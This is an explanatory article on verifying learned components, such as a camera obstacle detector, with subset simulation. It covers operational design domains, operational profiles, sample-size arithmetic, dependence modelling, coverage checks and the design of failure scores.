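# Verifying AI components across an operational design domain with subset simulation

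## Why rare failures of a learned component are hard to measure

Subset simulation is a statistical method for estimating the probability of failures too rare to count by ordinary random testing. Structural engineers introduced it in 2001 to estimate how likely a building is to fail in an earthquake. Researchers now also apply it to learned components, the parts of an automated system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

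A camera-based obstacle detector in a car is meant to report anything standing in the car's path. Suppose one is designed for daylight driving at up to 80 km/h, including in rain short of a downpour and fog that leaves at least 100 metres of visibility, with the sun at any angle and obstacles 10 to 100 metres away, and that it misses about one obstacle in 100,000 under those conditions. Nobody knows that rate in advance, and measuring it can take millions of tests.

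### The conditions, the component and the failure

The list of conditions is the detector's operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which also defines the six levels of driving automation. An ODD is the set of operating conditions for which designers built a driving automation system or one of its features, including limits of weather, place and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of the document's examples is a driverless vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, presents the same definition as the current consensus. SAE International wrote the definition for road vehicles, but Wiesbrock (2026),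 in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, applies the idea to obstacle detection for trains.

An ODD leaves open how often each condition turns up. Thick fog at 80 km/h and a clear noon at 30 km/h both lie inside the detector's ODD, yet a driver meets the second far more often. A failure rate depends on those frequencies, so the tester lays a probability distribution over the ODD. This distribution is the operational profile, π(x), where x stands for one combination of fog, sun angle, rain, distance and speed. (Obtaining a believable π is a large job in its own right.)

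A failure probability for the detector is not an accident rate, because the detector is only one component of the car. SAE International groups detecting, recognising and classifying objects together with responding to them, and the detector does only the first part. If the detector misses an obstacle, a radar may still pick it up, or the next second of video may show it more clearly. The car can also hit an obstacle that the detector reported correctly if the brakes are poor.

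Each test puts one obstacle in front of the camera under one combination x and plays a second of real or simulated video. The detector passes if it reports the obstacle within that second and fails otherwise. (False alarms are a different kind of failure with their own probability.) The five numbers in x do not fully determine the outcome, since a grey coat is harder to see in fog than a yellow one and camera noise varies from frame to frame. Adding such factors to x, each with its own distribution, solves this. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, do the same with the uncertain parameters of a building model. The failure region is the set of combinations in which the detector fails. It may consist of several separate patches, such as low sun straight into the lens and grey obstacles in fog.

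The failure probability p is the share of the operational profile that falls in the failure region. As an integral, in the form that Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, gives for engineering structures, it reads

p = ∫ I(x) π(x) dx

where I(x) is 1 if the detector fails under x and 0 if it passes. With p = 10⁻⁵, a car that meets ten obstacles an hour would miss one in about 10,000 hours of driving. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, work with a closely related quantity for image classifiers, the probability of misclassification per input. They cut the input space into small cells and weight the classifier's robustness in each cell by the operational profile.

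Because π(x) is inside the integral, p depends on both the detector and the profile. Wiesbrock illustrates this with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both measurements are correct for their test sets, but with cats and dogs in the ratio found in Germany, about four to three, the accuracy is 90.7%. A tester who filled half the obstacle detector's test set with fog would misestimate p in the same way.

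### What one miss proves

A programmer who finds a wrong output in ordinary software can usually trace it to a line of code and correct it. Wiesbrock argues that this does not work for a trained network. Nobody knows what its individual parameters mean, so the error cannot be traced to a faulty line. Work on misclassified images, such as a panda labelled a gibbon, also suggests that anyone who looks for a counterexample will find one. If a single error were enough to reject a component, no learned component would pass, even one that errs less often than what it replaces. The claim about the detector therefore has to be statistical, namely that its probability of failure under a stated profile is below some limit.

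A single miss can be very informative, depending on how the tester found it. If a detector's failure probability p is 10⁻⁵, the chance of any miss in the first hundred random tests is about one in a thousand, so a miss there is strong evidence that p is much higher. A miss that an engineer finds after a week of searching for difficult combinations of conditions shows only that some inputs cause failures, which everyone had assumed. Developers can respond to either miss by retraining the detector on more images of that kind, but retraining may also change its behaviour on other images, and the retrained detector has a new p.

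An average can also hide a much higher failure rate for some groups or conditions. Wiesbrock imagines a system that must miss no more than one person in 10⁸ on a railway track. It misses light-skinned people with probability 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people with probability 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸, and the system meets the requirement when it plainly should not. Similarly, if thick fog makes up 1% of the profile, an obstacle detector that misses one obstacle in a thousand in thick fog, and next to none otherwise, has p = 10⁻⁵. Assessing the detector in fog requires a second figure, with the profile restricted to foggy conditions.

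### The price of random testing

The integral cannot be calculated with a formula because the boundary of the failure region is not known in advance. Testing on a regular grid does not help much because it takes too many tests. With twenty values per condition, five conditions require 3.2 million tests and ten require about 10¹³.

Crude Monte Carlo replaces the grid with random draws. The tester draws n combinations from the operational profile, runs the detector on each, counts the misses and divides by n. Each test is a toss of a very lopsided coin, so the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that, divided by p, is the coefficient of variation d, which is the typical error as a fraction of the true value:

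d = √((1 − p)/(n p)), so that n = (1 − p)/(p d²)

For p = 10⁻⁵ and an error of 10%, n is about 10⁷. When p is small, the formula requires the expected number of misses, n p, to equal 1/d². An error of 10% therefore needs about 100 misses however rare they are, and observing them takes more samples when p is smaller.

A tester who needs only an upper bound on p can run far fewer tests. The detector passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that makes this probability less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence therefore takes about 300,000 tests with no failures.

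| Failure probability p | Tests to estimate p within 10% | Tests to estimate p within 30% | Clean tests to support "below p" at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 100,000 | 11,000 | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 million | 110,000 | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 million | 1.1 million | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 million | 11 million | 3 million |

The figures in the last column apply only to a run without a miss. A detector with p = 5 × 10⁻⁶, twice as good as the limit of 10⁻⁵, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 tests without one. A plan that tolerates one miss needs about 474,000 tests. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a fairer trial, in which the tester fixes in advance the chances of rejecting a good detector and of accepting a bad one. With both set at 5%, and "good" meaning half the limit, the formula gives about 3.2 million tests. If the developers retrain the detector after a miss, the tester has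 to start again from zero, because the count applies only to one fixed detector.

The same arithmetic fits a calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, about whole cars on real roads. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (Fadaie, 2019) reproduces the figures. Human drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. Measuring the fleet's own death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance and 400 years to cover the second.

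Crude Monte Carlo is still the right method when the tester can run enough tests. Beck and Zuev stress that its accuracy does not depend on the number of input variables or the shape of the failure region, and Zuev adds that engineers often use it to check other methods. If the requirement on the detector is 10⁻³, 100,000 tests are enough. At twenty tests a second, ten million tests take about six days on one machine. In either case, a more sophisticated method would save little time and introduce new sources of error.

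Rare failures are hard to measure when each test is slow. If a faithful simulation of fog, glare and a wet lens takes ten seconds, ten million tests take more than three years on one machine, or twelve days on a hundred, and every retrained version of the detector needs the same again. Running that many tests on a track is impractical, and testers can't schedule fog. Recorded footage needs labels, which Wiesbrock counts as a heavy expense. Aviation has the same difficulty. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) cite expensive simulators and risky test scenarios among their reasons for seeking a more efficient method than plain sampling. Their work supplements the certification of learned components for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

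### Reaching failure in stages

Subset simulation avoids waiting for rare failures by approaching them in steps. Au and Beck (2001), in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, write a small failure probability as a product of larger conditional ones. For the detector, the tester might run a thousand random tests, keep the hundred that came closest to a miss, and make small random changes to their conditions until there are a thousand new tests at least as close. The closest hundred of those start the next round. Each round reaches conditions about ten times rarer than the last, and five factors of 0.1 multiply to 10⁻⁵. Beck and Zuev's approximate formula, which assumes well-chosen random changes, gives about 800 times fewer tests than crude Monte Carlo at p = 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁵ the factor is 120, which would cut the detector's ten million tests to about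 80,000. The method comes from structural reliability, the study of how likely buildings and bridges are to fail under uncertain loads. Au and Beck tried it on a simple oscillator under random shaking and on a model of a five-storey building in an earthquake. It needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so it can be used on a neural network.

The sway of a building's roof is a natural measure of how close the building came to failing, but for a detector that either reports an obstacle or stays silent, someone has to devise a score. Recent work such as *SCARCE* (2026) even learns this score from examples of failure.

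Before running subset simulation, the tester must turn the ODD into a probability distribution and then choose a score for how close a case is to failure. After the run, the tester checks the estimate, because the random changes can settle in one part of the failure region (low sun, say) and never reach another (fog). Any claim the tester then makes about the detector can be no more reliable than the distribution and the simulator.

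## Turning the operating conditions into a probability distribution

To draw random tests from the obstacle detector's one-sentence ODD, the tester first rewrites it as an ODD characterisation, an explicit list of parameters that a computer can use. The tester then has to find out how often each combination of values occurs on the road, which is much harder.

### Listing the conditions

Each parameter in the list, such as visibility in metres, has a range. Constraints remove combinations that cannot happen, such as snow at 25°C. Dependencies record which of the remaining values tend to occur together. For example, fog is more common at dawn than at noon, though it can occur at both. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy of an ODD, and the relations between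 parameters its ontology. The paper notes that the ranges are often obvious, but the relations can be almost impossible to write down in advance when they depend on something as complicated as the weather.

The standard taxonomy for road vehicles is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023). It has three branches, which are scenery (roads, junctions, signs and other fixed features), environmental conditions (weather, dust, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). An ODD in this format is a set of statements that include attributes, exclude them or attach conditions to them. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, reduces each statement to a comparison between an attribute and a value, so that "motorways only, no pedestrians, up to 60 km/h" becomes three conditions that a program can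 check. ASAM, an industry standards association, has a machine-readable format called OpenODD for use in simulators. Engineers then build test scenarios from the ODD by adding the actions of other road users, such as a lorry braking hard in rain.

ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, meaning the conditions in the place where the vehicle will drive. The ODD is part of the design, but how often each condition occurs depends on the place. A detector sold in both Lisbon and Bergen has one ODD, two operational profiles and therefore two failure probabilities. Bergen's downpours lie outside the ODD, so they do not count towards p, however often the car encounters them.

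*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from data instead of scenarios, and was written as groundwork for an aviation standard on machine learning. It groups parameters into environmental ones outside the aircraft, such as air temperature or the brightness and blur of a camera image; operational ones, such as altitude; and system health. The system health group covers, for example, whether the component must still work after a sensor has failed. ISO leaves the vehicle's internal condition to an annex.

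The larger difference is that Kaakai and colleagues also classify the data a component may receive in operation. Their example is a takeoff function with a learned model that covers speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from sea level to 15,000 feet.

| Category | Meaning | Example for the takeoff model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
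| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | A corner that never occurs in operation | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.5, which a heavy cargo aircraft can reach |
| Inlier | Outside data that an error has moved inside | 20,000 ft wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Data inside the ranges that a missing parameter would have excluded | Takeoff in warmer air than the training data covered |

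Inliers and novelties are the difficult cases because every value looks ordinary. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a monitor may never catch a novelty, because engineers who knew which feature to check would already have made it a parameter. The obstacle detector has the same weakness. Its list of conditions omits whether the road is still wet after rain, so low sun glaring off wet asphalt falls inside the ODD although nobody decided that it should.

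### Why ranges give no failure probability

Wiesbrock's two testers both stayed inside the same domain, photographs of dogs and cats, but measured scores of 94% and 86%. Either could have calculated the true score of 90.7% from their existing results by weighting the score for each animal by its share in Germany (3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95%). This correction requires the true shares and a separate score for each class, neither of which is in a list of ranges.

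If a tester doesn't know the frequencies and treats all values in a range as equally likely, p depends on the scale used, even when the range and the detector stay the same. The earlier detector misses one obstacle in a thousand in thick fog, so p = 10⁻⁵ when thick fog makes up 1% of driving. Suppose thick fog means 100 to 200 metres of visibility, and the list runs from 100 metres to 2 kilometres, with anything clearer counted as 2 kilometres. Spreading the tests evenly over the metres puts 5.3% of them in thick fog and gives p = 5.3 × 10⁻⁵. Spreading them evenly over the logarithm of visibility, which is just as defensible, puts 23% there and gives p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴.

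The tester also needs to know how often conditions occur together, which can't be worked out from their separate frequencies. Suppose the sun is low 10% of the time, thick fog is present 1% of the time, and a second detector fails only when the two coincide, missing one obstacle in a hundred. If sun and fog are independent, they coincide 0.1% of the time and p is 10⁻⁵. If fog occurs only when the sun is low, they coincide 1% of the time and p is 10⁻⁴. Fog is more common in the morning and evening, so the true value is probably somewhere in between.

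### Building the distribution from averages and rules

Wiesbrock proposes writing such a distribution by hand as a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON). An ontology here is a structured list of the things that can occur in a scene and the properties they can have. The modeller divides each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind. Choosing one class for each property defines an abstract test case, and the PEON assigns each one a probability.

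The classes should be fine enough that the component is about equally likely to fail anywhere within one of them. Wiesbrock calls this the uniformity hypothesis and admits that hardly anyone can satisfy it systematically with realistic effort. He advises making the classes as fine as possible.

The modeller begins with marginal distributions, which give the frequency of each property regardless of the others. Weather services publish figures such as how often it rains heavily in Germany, across all seasons and hours. Each of the four seasons gets a probability of one quarter. Wind speed follows a Weibull distribution, so the modeller stores its parameters and the software calculates how often the wind is strong.

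The standard tool for modelling dependencies between properties is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each property has a table of probabilities for every combination of the properties that influence it. Wiesbrock considers these tables unmanageable for a whole ODD, because splitting one class means changing many of them. The modeller therefore writes short rules, which an algorithm uses to fill in the tables.

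The simplest rules are logical, such as "no snow when it is warm". Suppose it is cold 30% of the time and snows 5% of the time. If temperature and snow were independent, it would be warm with snow 3.5% of the time. The rule sets that probability to zero, and the marginals then fix the rest: 5% cold with snow, 25% cold without snow, and 70% warm without snow. The algorithm looks for a coupling, which is a joint distribution with prescribed marginals, that also obeys the rule.

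Other rules describe a tendency. Temperature T roughly follows an arch F(t) over the time of day t, highest around the middle of the day. Among all couplings P(T, t) of the two marginals, the algorithm picks the one that keeps temperatures closest to the arch on average, by minimising

Σ |T − F(t)| P(T, t)

This is an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to move probability from one distribution to another with the smallest total penalty. Real days vary, so the result follows the arch too closely, and the modeller can add noise, controlled by a parameter β. For classes numbered in order, the algorithm weights each pairing of classes i and j in proportion to exp(−β(i − j)²), then rescales the rows and columns until the marginals are right again. A large β makes the two properties strongly dependent, and they become independent as β approaches zero.

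Once every rule is a table, the Bayesian network is complete and the software can sample from it. It picks the season and hour, then a temperature given those, then precipitation given the temperature, and so on down the diagram. The result is an abstract test such as "fast train, light rain". To make it concrete, the software draws a number uniformly from each class's range, so "fast", defined as 50 to 150 km/h, might become 87 km/h.

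Wiesbrock gives a worked example for obstacle detection on railways. Each line in the model has three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. In the example, 10% of lines are urban and 40% carry freight. A rule marked "linear" makes high-speed lines straighter and their sections longer. Three of four signal types appear beside the track, along with a station, a wood and two roads with cars on them. A German research project, AI-LOK, used a rudimentary version to generate cases, rendered them in simulators and used them to test an object detector.

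For plain random testing, Wiesbrock adds a stopping rule. The tester draws enough cases from the model to estimate the failure rate within a chosen margin, and the component passes if the measured rate is below the limit by more than that margin. With a limit of 10⁻⁵, a measured rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a margin of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, this takes about 3.1 million tests at 95% confidence. Subset simulation doesn't require that many tests, but it still needs the distribution.

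Wiesbrock cites earlier experiments, on a simple example, in which even rough models of the distribution predicted performance significantly better than test sets that combined classes evenly. This is believable for an accuracy near 90%, because an error of a few percentage points in one class's share hardly changes the average. But a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ may depend almost entirely on one rare class, and the modeller's choices of β and class boundaries can then determine the estimate. The railway model also ignores the fact that drivers slow down near a level crossing, and it uses uniform distributions for its actors for lack of anything better. A full trial on a real component, with a comparison against conventional methods, has yet to be done.

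### Records, experts and learned boundaries

Where the system already operates, recorded data can replace much of this guesswork. *Integration of Vine Copula Dependence Structures into Subset Simulation* (Höhndorf, Wang and colleagues, 2018) estimates how likely an airline's aircraft are to run off the end of a runway. Its physical model has twelve inputs, including headwind, landing mass, touchdown point and the delay before the pilot brakes. The distribution of each input comes from recorded data on real landings, which commercial airlines are legally required to monitor. Testers of driving functions similarly derive distributions from recorded cut-ins, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead.

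Records are sparse in the conditions where rare failures occur. Of ten thousand landings, only about ten are in the worst thousandth for tailwind, and any curve fitted to those ten is partly a guess. The problem is less severe for runway overruns, because an overrun usually comes from several mild deviations together, such as a slightly fast approach, a slightly long flare before touchdown and a bit more tailwind than usual. Each of these is common enough to measure, but the combination is rare, so the way the inputs depend on one another matters at least as much as the extremes of any one of them.

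Experts fill the gaps, but they are better at setting limits on conditions than at estimating how often those conditions occur. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, define the conditions for a camera system that finds the runway during landing. The distance runs from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, the sideways angle from −4° to 4°, and the roll from −10° to 10°, with similar limits for three other quantities. They then work out what these limits imply for the image, such as where in the frame the runway can appear. They ask for data that are complete (covering every part of the ODD) and representative (also matching a specified distribution). But when they check representativeness, they assume the test images represent the ODD and compare the training images with them. This check doesn't establish whether either set resembles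 a year of real landings.

Wiesbrock suggests that where statistics are missing, a modeller can use theory, such as the central limit theorem, under which sums of many small independent effects follow a bell curve. This is reasonable for the middle of a distribution but unreliable for cases as rare as one in 100,000, because bell curves often fall off faster than real data there.

Christensen and colleagues skip the experts and learn the ODD from data. They place a smooth bump αᵢ(x), with height 1, on each recorded operating point. The bumps combine into a score

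α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

which is close to 1 near recorded points and falls to 0 far from them. A condition x belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. If a point that engineers know to be outside scores too high, the algorithm shrinks the bump most responsible and repeats until the point is safely out. This handles curved and hollow shapes that a simple envelope around the data would fill in.

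The method finds only a boundary. Before placing the bumps, the software merges near-identical records. It keeps the number of visits as evidence, but this number doesn't affect the boundary's shape, so a condition recorded ten thousand times counts the same as one recorded once. This is sensible for certification, since rare conditions also belong to the ODD. But a tester who wants π(x) still has to estimate how often conditions occur inside the boundary.

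### Moving to independent normal variables

Subset simulation makes small random changes to test conditions, but raw conditions are awkward to change this way. A step of 5 is large for sun elevation in degrees but tiny for visibility in metres. A step in speed can leave the ODD, and a step that makes the rain heavier without reducing visibility can produce weather that hardly ever occurs. The usual remedy is to have the algorithm change independent standard normal variables, which have a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and to translate them into real conditions before each test. Höhndorf and colleagues need this translation because the version of subset simulation they use assumes independent standard normal inputs.

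For a single condition the translation is

x = F⁻¹(Φ(u))

Here Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u, and F is the corresponding function for the real condition. Together they map each u to the value of the real condition at the same percentile. If speed is uniform between 0 and 80 km/h, u = 1.28 is at the 90th percentile and becomes 72 km/h, while u = 3 becomes 79.9 km/h. No value of u gives a speed above 80 km/h, so a bounded variable stays within its bounds without any extra rule.

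The Rosenblatt transformation extends this to dependent conditions by taking them in order:

x₁ = F₁⁻¹(Φ(u₁)), x₂ = F₂⁻¹(Φ(u₂) | x₁), x₃ = F₃⁻¹(Φ(u₃) | x₁, x₂), …

The translation from u to x sets each condition using its distribution given the conditions already set. Let x₁ be the hour and x₂ the visibility, and suppose visibility falls below 200 metres 3% of the time at dawn and 0.2% of the time at noon. Since u₂ = −2 is at the 2.3rd percentile, it translates to visibility below 200 metres at dawn but above 200 metres at noon. The algorithm can therefore move u₁ and u₂ independently, and the translation restores the dependence between hour and visibility. A PEON suits this well because its Bayesian network already contains each property's distribution given the ones before it.

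Often the tester has only the marginals and a table of correlations. The Nataf transformation makes do with those. It turns the independent u into correlated normal variables z = L u, where L is a matrix that produces the wanted correlations, and then converts each zᵢ separately with xᵢ = Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ(zᵢ)). (Correlations change a little in the conversion, so the tester has to correct for that when choosing L.)

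Nataf is convenient, but it can be inaccurate at the extremes, which is the region that matters. It assumes that the conditions, whatever their marginals, depend on one another the way normal variables do, and this dependence fades at the extremes. If the normal variables have a correlation of 0.5, then when one condition is in its worst thousandth, the other is also in its worst thousandth about 5% of the time. For the worst millionth, the figure is below 0.5%. If a storm drives rain, wind and darkness to their extremes together, Nataf will make the combination too rare and the estimate of p too low.

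Vine copulas are more flexible. A copula describes how variables depend on one another, separately from their marginals. A vine builds a copula for many variables from copulas for pairs, each of which can have its own shape. Höhndorf and colleagues fit one to the recorded landings and build it into subset simulation. *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies* (2017) combines vines inferred from data with other reliability methods, using two truss structures as examples. Vines have more parameters to estimate from the same limited records.

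Categories such as road type don't fit this neatly, because nothing lies halfway between a motorway and a village street. One option is to divide a normal variable into slices, one per road type. This works, but the order of the slices is arbitrary and a tiny step across a boundary changes the whole scene, so a test that came close to failure may have neighbours that came nowhere near it. If a category reflects a natural scale, that scale can replace it. For example, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, suggest replacing "time of day" with a range of brightness.

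For true categories, the cleanest solution is to estimate the failure probability separately for each setting and add up the results, weighted by how common the setting is. Höhndorf and colleagues do this for discrete settings such as flap position and a dry runway. If the detector spends 50% of its time on motorways with p = 10⁻⁶, 30% on country roads with 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 20% in towns with 4 × 10⁻⁵, its overall p is 10⁻⁵, and four fifths of that comes from towns. However, the number of runs multiplies quickly, and three road types, four kinds of precipitation and two camera models already require 24.

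### Covering the ODD and sampling it

A test set drawn from the operational profile is suitable for estimating p, but it mostly contains ordinary driving, so it is a poor way to show that every condition in the ODD has been tested. Under European guidance for learned components in aviation, developers should show this coverage as well, and Stefani and colleagues offer a procedure for doing so.

The engineer first merges related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, where this loses nothing important. The engineer then lists the relations between parameters, separating those that follow from physics from those that only data can reveal, and uses the physical ones to rule out combinations that cannot occur or cannot matter. Next, the engineer divides what remains into bins, with finer bins for parameters that have more influence on safety. Each combination of bins is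 a cell, and the engineer counts the cells that contain at least one test. Coverage is complete only when every cell contains a test, so the engineer adds any empty cell to a list of tests to run next.

Stefani and colleagues try this on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots when another aircraft comes near. Its five variables are the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the seconds until they are closest, and the previous advice. Binning these gives 55,296,000 cells. Holding the other aircraft in level flight and dropping the previous advice leaves 192,000. A near-collision means an altitude gap under 100 feet, and an aircraft at the maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute can change altitude by 533 feet in ten seconds. They therefore remove cells with ten seconds left and a gap of more than 633 feet. They also remove cells in which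 the aircraft are already moving apart, which leaves 76,416. An existing database of 1.97 million rows of simulation data, collected for other purposes, covers 2,001 of these cells, or 2.62%.

That last figure is the most useful result in the study because it shows how little of a domain even a very large set of tests can cover. The claim that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination is less well supported. Physics accounts for the reduction from 192,000 to 76,416, but the much larger cut before it came from leaving out two variables. One of them, the previous advice, is part of the system's own state, so a failure that occurs only after a particular piece of advice can go undetected in a cell that counts as covered. Aircraft that are moving apart can also start to converge if the system gives bad advice, which is what the tests are meant to find. The case study treats all values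 as equally critical, so it doesn't test the part of the method that sizes bins by their influence on safety.

Full coverage would guarantee a test in every cell, which an average does not. If a cell has a probability of 10⁻⁶ under the profile, 300,000 random tests have only a 26% chance of landing in it, so the component could fail every time in that cell and the average could still be excellent. Coverage also does not depend on π, so errors in the frequencies would not invalidate it.

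Coverage does not establish failure rates. After one passed test in a cell, the failure rate there could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. Stefani and colleagues likewise say that a covered cell is one that somebody has tried, which is necessary for safety but not sufficient. Coverage also gives a cell whose conditions occur once a century the same weight as one whose conditions occur every minute.

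The two kinds of evidence can share tests. Wiesbrock shows how to reuse an old test set by sorting it into the classes of a PEON and weighting each class's failure rate by its probability, as in the dogs and cats example. This works only if every class that matters contains tests, which a coverage check can determine. The weighted figure also has a larger statistical error than the number of tests suggests, because a few tests in a common class may account for most of the weight. Subset simulation cannot replace the coverage check, since after its first round it concentrates its tests near failure and does not test the rest of the ODD.

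### What the network sees

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, University of York safety researchers Ryan and McDermid (2024) question the assumption made so far that fog, sun angle and distance are the right things to list. People describe a street in terms of weather, road layout and traffic, but a neural network receives an array of numbers and may have learned to respond to something that matches none of these terms. For example, a widely used detector labels a piece of street art on a building as a bus, and no ODD has an entry for such murals. Conditions that are hard for people, such as fog and rain, may not be the ones that are hard for the network. Ryan and McDermid conclude that relying too much on a human-centred domain leads to false confidence. They would instead examine the trained network to find the domain in which it actually works, though they are unsure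 how feasible this is.

Cappi and colleagues offer a partial answer. They ask experts to sort the contents of a landing image by how much each should matter. The runway's shape and main markings are essential, the control tower is helpful, and the colour of the surrounding fields should be irrelevant. Explainability methods, which trace a network's output back to parts of the image, can then show what the network used. If it relied on the fields, it has a bias that engineers need to remove. If it relied on something sensible that nobody had listed, the experts add it to the list. Tyre marks were found this way, though the network should still cope with a runway that has none. This is close to the interrogation that Ryan and McDermid want, but it catches only features that a person can recognise and name once a method has pointed to them.

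A second reply is that p is the share of cases in which the component fails, and a tester can count those cases without understanding them. If the tester draws images at random from real driving, murals appear as often as they do on real streets, and the misses they cause count toward p whether or not "mural" is a parameter. The York objection is therefore weak against an overall average estimated from random field samples, but it still applies when someone breaks the average down by condition or claims to have covered the ODD.

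Subset simulation lacks this protection because it has to adjust the conditions of each test, which requires parameters it can change and a simulator that responds to them. If the simulated town has no murals, the tests produce no misses caused by murals, and the estimate of p is too low by exactly the probability of those misses. Testers can reduce this error by randomly varying many more things in the simulator, such as textures, clothing and clutter, each with its own distribution. Stefani and colleagues concede that coverage has a related limit, because scenes that look alike to a person may be very different to the network, and vice versa. An even spread of tests over the listed conditions can therefore be very uneven over what the network responds to.

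## Scoring how close a component comes to failure

In each round, subset simulation keeps the tests that came closest to failure and generates new tests from them, so the tester needs a number that measures closeness. The performance function g(x) gives this number, which is positive when the component passes and zero or below when it fails. Structural engineers also call it the limit-state function, because g(x) = 0 marks the limit between passing and failing.

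Subset simulation needs a score that shows how close each test came to failure, which a pass or fail result does not. If the obstacle detector misses one obstacle in 100,000, a thousand random tests have a 99% chance of containing no miss, and the tester cannot tell which hundred came closest. Picking a hundred at random would not help, because small changes to those tests are no more likely to produce a miss than fresh random tests. Earlier methods for studying power grids had the same problem because they classed each state of a grid as either secure or failed. Hua, Bie and colleagues, in *Extracting rare failure events in composite system reliability evaluation via subset simulation*, replaced the two classes with a graded measure of adequacy, calculated by linear programming, which allowed them to apply subset simulation.

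A score with only a few possible values causes a less obvious error, because many tests can tie at the threshold. Suppose the camera takes 20 frames during the test second, and the score is the number of frames in which the detector reports the obstacle, so that zero is a miss. Of 1,000 tests, 700 score 20, 250 score 19 and 50 score less. The hundredth-lowest score is 19, but 300 tests score 19 or less. If the software keeps all 300 but multiplies by 0.1 instead of 0.3, its estimate of p is a third of what it should be. *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (Walter, 2015) shows that the usual estimator does not converge to the right answer with such scores, and gives three corrected versions. *An adaptive subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub) also finds that the standard algorithm performs poorly with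 these scores, which are common in network reliability.

### What a good score must do

The order in which the score ranks the tests matters much more than the size of the score. If the tester replaces g with g³, the same hundred tests come closest to failure, the next round starts from those tests, and the estimate does not change. The same is true of any function that increases with g and is zero when g is zero. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, contrasts this with extreme value theory, which fits a curve to near-collisions and extrapolates it to collisions. That curve depends on the values themselves, so changing the scale can change the estimate.

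The position of zero matters because it defines what counts as a failure. If the car's software acts on any detection with a confidence of at least 0.4 and the tester puts zero at 0.5, the result is the failure probability of a system with a stricter threshold than the car's.

The score should fall steadily toward zero as conditions get worse. If it stays flat and then drops suddenly, tests just before the drop score the same as tests far from it, so the scores can't guide the search.

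The score must also be comparable between kinds of condition. Suppose fog lowers the detector's confidence gradually, from 0.9 to 0.5, while low sun leaves it at 0.9 until the glare covers the obstacle and then cuts it to 0.1. The tests kept after the first round will nearly all be foggy, even if low sun causes just as many misses. Åsljung warns that subset simulation explores some parts of the parameter space less when the scores for different types of scenario are not comparable. *Robustness of subset simulation to functional forms* (2018) addresses the same weakness in systems that can fail in several ways, and proposes a version of the algorithm that depends less on how engineers write the score for each type of failure. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, objects more generally that the method relies on unstated assumptions about the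 shape of the failure region. A bad score can make the run miss part of that region altogether, so the tester has to check for this afterwards.

For systems that change randomly over time, the best score is known to be the committor, the probability that the system will go on to fail from its present state. *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) describes how the choice of score affects the variance of adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation that copies promising runs partway through. With many runs, the committor gives the smallest possible variance. The variance with other scores can reach 2p(1 − p)/n, twice that of crude Monte Carlo, where p is the failure probability and n is the number of runs. For p = 10⁻⁵ and 100,000 runs, the typical error works out to about 1% with the committor, 100% with crude Monte Carlo and up to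 141% with the worst score.

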